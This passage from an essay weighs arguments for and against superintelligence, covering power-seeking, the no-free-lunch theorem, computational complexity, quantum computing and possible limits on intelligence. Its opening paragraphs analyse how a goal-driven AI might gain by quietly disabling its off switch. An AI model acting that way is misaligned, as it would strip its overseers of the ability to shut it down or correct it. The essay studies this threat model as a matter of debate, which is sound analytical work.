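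Cegłowski rejects the premise that Pinker and Bostrom share. He thinks a complex mind would probably have complex motives. An AI meant to fill the world with paper clips might write poems about them instead. His cleverest friend spent his time smoking cannabis and playing *World of Warcraft*, and an AI might likewise do nothing but persuade us to bring it brownies. These examples refute the claim that every intelligent agent must be ambitious, but they do not show that ambition is unlikely. MIRI points out that a company can pursue the simple goal of increasing its value through a very complicated organisation. It adds that developers have commercial reasons to build systems that solve a wide range of problems, and none to build one that only plays *World of Warcraft*.

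The most serious reply to Pinker is that a system could seek power without loving it, because whatever it is trying to do, it will usually have a better chance if it keeps running and has more money, information and computing power. AI researchers call these convergent instrumental goals, because agents with very different final goals would have reason to pursue them. Suppose a system cares only about finishing a task, and will finish it unless somebody switches it off first, which has a 10% chance of happening. If it can disable the switch without risk, its chance of success rises from 90% to 100%.

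The comparison with jet planes does not refute this argument, because a jet does not choose between plans. But the argument's conclusion does not hold in every case. If trying to disable the switch carried a 20% risk that people would notice and end the task, the chance of success would fall to 80%, and the system would do better to leave the switch alone. A system with a small task that ends in ten minutes also has little use for more money or hardware. MIRI accepts that developers might be able to build systems with such limited aims, but expects this to take deliberate work, because a goal of getting as much as possible is easier to specify than one of getting enough.

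A more capable system would probably find more ways to disable an off switch unnoticed, so greater ability could give it more reason to seek power even if its goals had not changed. Pinker's distinction between intelligence and motivation does not rule this out. The argument still assumes that the system pursues an open-ended goal and does not care enough about human control to preserve it.

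## Arguments that superintelligence is impossible

Some critics think nobody needs to worry about a superintelligence's goals, because nobody could ever build one. To support this conclusion, they have to show that there is a limit on what machines can do and that it is close to human ability. A limit far above human ability would still allow superintelligence.

Not every sceptic claims that superintelligence is impossible. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, Cerf (2026) suggested to Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, that he had long called the concept absurd. Jordan replied that it was not absurd, but was a term from science fiction. His complaint is about how people discuss AI and has no bearing on what they could build.

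Chollet's 2017 essay contains several of the most common arguments. Critics knew it as "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", but the Lifeboat Foundation reposted it as *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, a milder title that suits it better. Chollet expected civilisation to produce superhuman AI eventually, and denied only that such an AI could design something greater than itself. But some of his premises, if true, would also be reasons to doubt that superintelligence is possible.

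### The "no free lunch" theorem

Chollet wrote that there is no such thing as general intelligence, and cited a theorem as proof. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, considered a program that searches for the best of a finite number of options, such as the cheapest design for a bridge. A function f gives each option one of a finite number of possible costs. The program tries one option at a time, never the same one twice, and can use the costs it has seen so far to choose what to try next. After m tries it has a list of m costs, d. For any two search methods, a₁ and a₂,

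Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂)

where both sums run over every possible function f. Each list of costs is therefore equally common under both methods, and any score calculated from the list has the same average.

Suppose there are three boxes, each of which either holds a prize or is empty. There are 2³ = 8 ways to fill them. If someone opens two boxes and finds two prizes, only two of the eight ways remain, one with a prize in the last box and one without. Whatever the opened boxes contain, the next one is equally likely to hold a prize or be empty, so no strategy for choosing boxes is better than any other.

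This changes when the boxes follow a pattern. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions* (Igel and Toussaint, 2004) describes a sharper version of the theorem. When all the functions in a set are equally likely, every method has the same average performance if and only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling a function's values among the options always produces a function in the set. Suppose that whenever a box holds a prize, every box to its right does too. Only four ways to fill the boxes remain, with prizes in none of them, the last one, the last two or all three. Opening the right-hand box first finds a prize in three of the four cases, compared with one for the left-hand box.

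In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky objects that the theorem averages over all possible worlds, while the world we live in is orderly. He illustrates this with a rule for predicting coin flips that bears the name of the mathematician Laplace. If a coin has a fixed but unknown chance of landing heads, and every value of that chance is equally likely at the start, then after M heads and N tails the probability of tails on the next flip is

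(N + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After four heads and no tails, the probability that the next flip is tails is 1/6. If all sequences of flips were equally likely instead, we would learn nothing about the next flip from the four heads. Four heads followed by a fifth would be as likely as four heads followed by a tail, so the probability of tails would still be 1/2, even after a thousand heads.

Averaged over all sequences, Laplace's rule does no better than guessing. It does much better than guessing in a world with biased coins, and only slightly worse if the coin is fair. A person is more general still. If the flips repeat the pattern heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule ends up giving heads a probability of 1/3 every time, while a person notices the pattern and predicts nearly every flip. We can therefore call one method more general than another in our world, even though the two do equally well on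 average over all conceivable worlds.

Wolpert and Macready made much the same point, explaining that search methods work well in practice when they suit the problems people actually have. If the theorem ruled out general intelligence, it would also rule out physics, because physicists' predictions are no better than guesses when averaged over every conceivable universe. The reference page *No Free Lunch Theorems* describes Wolpert's related result about learning as a formal version of David Hume's problem of induction, that logic doesn't guarantee the future will resemble the past.

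The dispute returned in December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun, an AI researcher, thinks people only seem general to themselves, and that he gave our poor play at chess as an example. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but said that brains and AI models can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. The words "in theory" make this a weak defence, because a lookup table could also answer any question in theory.

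LeCun's position is compatible with machines surpassing us. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, proposes replacing the goal of AGI with that of a system that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that we do. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with superhuman adaptable intelligence*, the paper uses the "no free lunch" theorem against definitions of AGI that claim true generality. This use of the theorem does not rule out superintelligence, which only has to be better than people at the problems people care about.

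### Bodies, culture and exceptional people

Chollet also argued that intelligence depends on a body and a culture. He doubted that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days, and he wrote that children who grow up without human company cannot learn language later. He thought that improving only the brain would not make an agent arbitrarily more intelligent, just as speeding up the conveyor belt does not by itself make a factory more productive.

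Yudkowsky answers that people could probably learn to steer an octopus-like robot from a console, as they have learned to drive cars and fly aeroplanes. He attributes the children's failure to evolution. Nearly every child in our past grew up among other people, so evolution didn't select for a brain that could develop without them. For the same reason, the part of the brain that handles vision doesn't develop properly in the dark. A designer might be able to build a mind that needs less help.

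Chollet is right that an AI needs some kind of experience. But that does not establish how much it needs, or whether getting it would take three days or thirty years. Language models have also learned a great deal from written culture without a human body or upbringing. The factory comparison is more useful as a reminder that bottlenecks elsewhere can slow down even a very clever system.

Chollet also argues that if the brain were what mattered most, people with exceptionally high IQs would solve problems everyone thought unsolvable and take over the world. In a blog post about the essay, the computer scientist Boaz Barak partly agrees. He observes that the individuals who changed history rarely did so through intelligence alone, and mentions the sad life of the child prodigy William James Sidis. But he adds that a simulated population of average people would speed up science if it were larger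 and faster than ours.

Yudkowsky's main reply is that people are too close together on his line from mouse to Einstein for the comparison to work. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times as large as other people's or ten thousand times as fast, and it could hardly have contained complicated new machinery. If an ability needed ten genes and half the population carried each one, only about one person in a thousand (1/2¹⁰) would have the full set, so evolution would have had little chance to favour the combination. Just as the cleverest chimpanzee's inability to build a rocket does not show that no primate can build one, the cleverest human's achievements are weak evidence about minds with a different design.

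### No brain has done it yet

Chollet wrote that "the intelligence of a single human, over a single lifetime, cannot design intelligence", because otherwise one of the billions of people who have lived would have done it. Mind Matters (2018), a news site about natural and artificial intelligence, quotes this and asks why we should expect to design a machine that can design an intelligence if we cannot design one ourselves.

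In *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, an online discussion of the essay, a commenter points out that this reasoning would show that nobody will ever solve any unsolved problem. By 1900, billions of people had lived without building an aeroplane. Most never tried, and light enough engines became available only shortly before the Wright brothers flew. Likewise, nearly everyone in history lived before computers existed.

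In the same passage, Chollet makes the better point that people make such advances together, with inherited tools. But an AI could use those tools too. To conclude that it still could not design a better AI, Chollet must assume that no single system can get much further with a problem than civilisation has. Yudkowsky gives chess and Go as counterexamples, and mentions an online chess game in which Kasparov, playing alone, beat thousands of people who chose their moves together. These examples refute the general premise, but they do not show that an AI could outdo the whole research community, because games are easier to practise than AI research.

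### Linear progress in science

Chollet's last main claim is that science advances linearly, even though far more people now work on it, using far more computers. He estimates that physics made about as much progress between 1950 and 2000 as in the fifty years before. He concludes that self-improving systems cannot achieve exponential progress in practice, because bottlenecks always appear.

Barak disagrees about the facts and thinks science has been accelerating because its results help produce more results. Computer simulations help physicists, for instance, and quantum physics helps engineers build computers. Yudkowsky broadly accepts Chollet's description of recent decades but blames bureaucracy. He also cites the growth of the world economy as a counterexample to the claim that no complex system grows exponentially. Since progress in physics has no agreed unit, Chollet and Barak could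 be describing the same history.

Suppose Chollet is right, and science makes one more unit of progress each time the total amount of research ever done doubles. A thousandfold increase in that total would add about ten units, and a millionfold increase about twenty. This is too slow for an intelligence explosion, but it could still lead to superintelligence, as could the slow growth described earlier.

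### Problems that outgrow every computer

Ramez Naam, among others, bases an argument on how quickly the computing time for some problems grows with their size. One such problem is finding a setting for a panel of switches that meets every condition on a list, such as "switch 3 or switch 8 must be on". A computer could try every setting, but n switches have 2ⁿ settings. At a billion settings a second, 30 switches take about one second, 60 take 37 years and 90 take 39 billion years. As with finding the shortest tour of twenty cities, a much faster computer could handle only slightly more switches.

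This is an example of an NP-hard problem. Nobody knows a method that solves every case of such a problem without an explosion in cost, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the writer Gwern Branwen, sets out the argument that critics build on this:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent system has to solve are NP-hard or similarly difficult.
2. Such tasks are feasible only when they are small.
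3. So even the best system can solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals.
4. Solving slightly larger ones brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.

Gwern accepts that the premises imply AI will have only small effects, but he finds every premise questionable or false. NP-hardness concerns methods that find an exact answer even in the worst case, which real problems seldom require. According to his essay, one program solved a planning problem equivalent to setting 926,857 switches to satisfy 11.3 million conditions. Trying every combination would have taken a number of steps about 279,000 digits long. Researchers have also found a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that is at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible one. People can change the problem too, for example by putting barcodes on a warehouse floor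 so that robots don't need to recognise their surroundings.

A small advantage can also be enough. In 2016 the chess program Komodo had an Elo rating of about 3,358, compared with a peak of 2,882 for Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player ever. Its expected score against him would be 94% per game. If we ignore draws and treat this as its chance of winning, it would win a five-game match 99.8% of the time, even though, like Carlsen, it cannot search every possible continuation. This reply works best for contests, including commercial ones, where being slightly better than a rival can decide who wins. It is weaker for problems set by nature, such as curing a disease, where being slightly better than another researcher does not make the problem solvable.

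Naam also applied the argument to designing minds. He reasoned that if the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, a system twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design one with only √2 ≈ 1.4 times the team's intelligence. The new system would be about 70% as intelligent as its designer, so self-improvement would stall. Gwern objects that the first system could do better just by copying itself.

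The square rule looks less discouraging if each system can build on the work of the last. Let the total effort needed to reach intelligence I be I², and let a system of intelligence I supply effort at the rate kI. Then

d(I²)/dt = kI, so dI/dt = k/2

and intelligence rises by the same amount every year. There is no runaway growth, but no ceiling either, even if the difficulty rises exponentially. Naam offered his argument against a sudden explosion, and for that purpose it has some force.

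Gwern quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that if NP-hard problems have no fast solution, brains are as limited as machines. To surpass us, a machine would only need better rules of thumb than the ones evolution gave us.

### A claimed proof about learning

In 2024 the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her colleagues claimed to have proved that nobody can produce human-like intelligence by machine learning with a feasible amount of computation. They imagined an engineer who can collect ideal examples of what a person might do in different situations. She must find a program of limited size that picks a suitable behaviour noticeably more often than chance. They argued that a fast general method for this task could also be used to solve NP-hard problems quickly, which almost nobody believes is possible.

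The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy replied that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about the examples. It requires the engineer's method to work for almost any relation between situations and behaviour, but human behaviour has a particular structure. He added that a repaired proof would need to define "human-like" precisely and account for each learning method learning some patterns more easily than others.

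Guerzhoy's objection resembles Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet. A task can be hopeless in general but manageable in the cases that occur in our world, as the puzzle with 926,857 switches was. Even a successful proof would not settle whether machines could surpass us without being human-like, as chess programs do.

### Quantum computers

Some enthusiasts make the opposite mistake and expect quantum computers to escape these limits. A quantum computer stores information in the states of very small physical systems. For certain problems, such as factoring a large number, it needs exponentially fewer steps than any known method on an ordinary computer. In *On quantum computing for artificial superintelligence*, Grabowska and Gunia (2024) trace through several writers, including Bostrom in 1998, the idea that such machines could lead to superintelligence.

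Grabowska and Gunia distinguish the speed-up from quantum computers from hypercomputation, which means solving problems that no ordinary computer could solve even with unlimited time and memory. One such problem is deciding, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. They argue that quantum computers cannot solve such problems either, because a finite space holds only a finite amount of information and a measurement reveals only part of a quantum state. They also find no evidence that intelligence depends on quantum effects.

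For the switch problem, the best general quantum search takes about 2^(n/2) steps instead of 2ⁿ. At a billion steps a second, the time for 60 switches falls from 37 years to about one second, but 120 switches still take 37 years. A quantum computer can therefore handle twice as many switches in the same time, but the time still grows exponentially with the number of switches.

Grabowska and Gunia go too far when they infer in their introduction that quantum computers cannot contribute to superintelligence. As far as anyone knows, people became intelligent without performing hypercomputation, so a machine presumably would not need it to surpass them. Quantum computers might still help by doing some useful calculation faster. In their abstract, Grabowska and Gunia conclude more carefully that quantum technology alone will not produce superintelligence, which is much easier to defend.

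### Are people already close to the limit?

Complexity theory and the theory of computation establish limits that apply to brains and computers alike, but neither shows that those limits are near human ability. Chollet has since argued that there is a limit near human ability. In posts from March 2026, which the economist Noah Smith quotes on his blog Noahpinion, Chollet calls it a misconception to think of intelligence as an unbounded quantity like height. He describes it as a "conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", and compares increasing it to making a ball rounder, which eventually makes hardly any difference. He thinks individual people are not quite at the bound yet.

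Such bounds exist. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, always guessing heads will be right 70% of the time, and no mind can do better using only the record of past flips. Smith also quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think that many important tasks have a high "irreducible error" and that people are already close to the limit on them. Better measurements may not help much. In a chaotic system where errors double every day, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends a forecast by only about ten days.

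But how close people are to the bound must depend on the task. People are far from perfect at multiplying ten-digit numbers, for example. With its developer's memory features, GPT-6 Astra needed about half as many actions as the human baseline in the ARC-AGI-3 games. Unless training on similar games explains that result, typical players were probably well short of the bound there too.

A bound on the conversion ratio also does not limit what a system can achieve. Suppose people learn from each experience 80% as well as a perfect learner would. The perfect learner would be only 1.25 times as efficient, but with a thousand times as much experience, it could know vastly more. Chollet acknowledges that machines will have advantages in speed and memory, but argues that people can get most of these from external tools. The tools do help, but a person who reads 250 words a minute needs about 67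 hours to read a million words of notes.

Smith suggested a year before Chollet that people might be close to the best possible at some kinds of judgement, such as recommending a film. He still expects machines to make an enormous difference, because owners can copy them and they can handle far more data than people. He cites the company Zeiss, which makes mirrors so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre. He says nobody can write down how Zeiss does it, because the knowledge consists of countless small techniques spread among its employees. An AI with enough sensors in a factory might discover such techniques quickly without being cleverer than any of the staff. He also speculates that some natural processes follow regularities too complicated for a person to grasp but not for a machine.

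If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, no machine will ever be much better than people at everything, so superintelligence is impossible if its definition includes every field. Bostrom's phrase "practically every field" allows exceptions, though it is unclear how many. Narayanan and Kapoor give one example, predicting that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections. Researchers can test this by comparing AI and human forecasts with the results.
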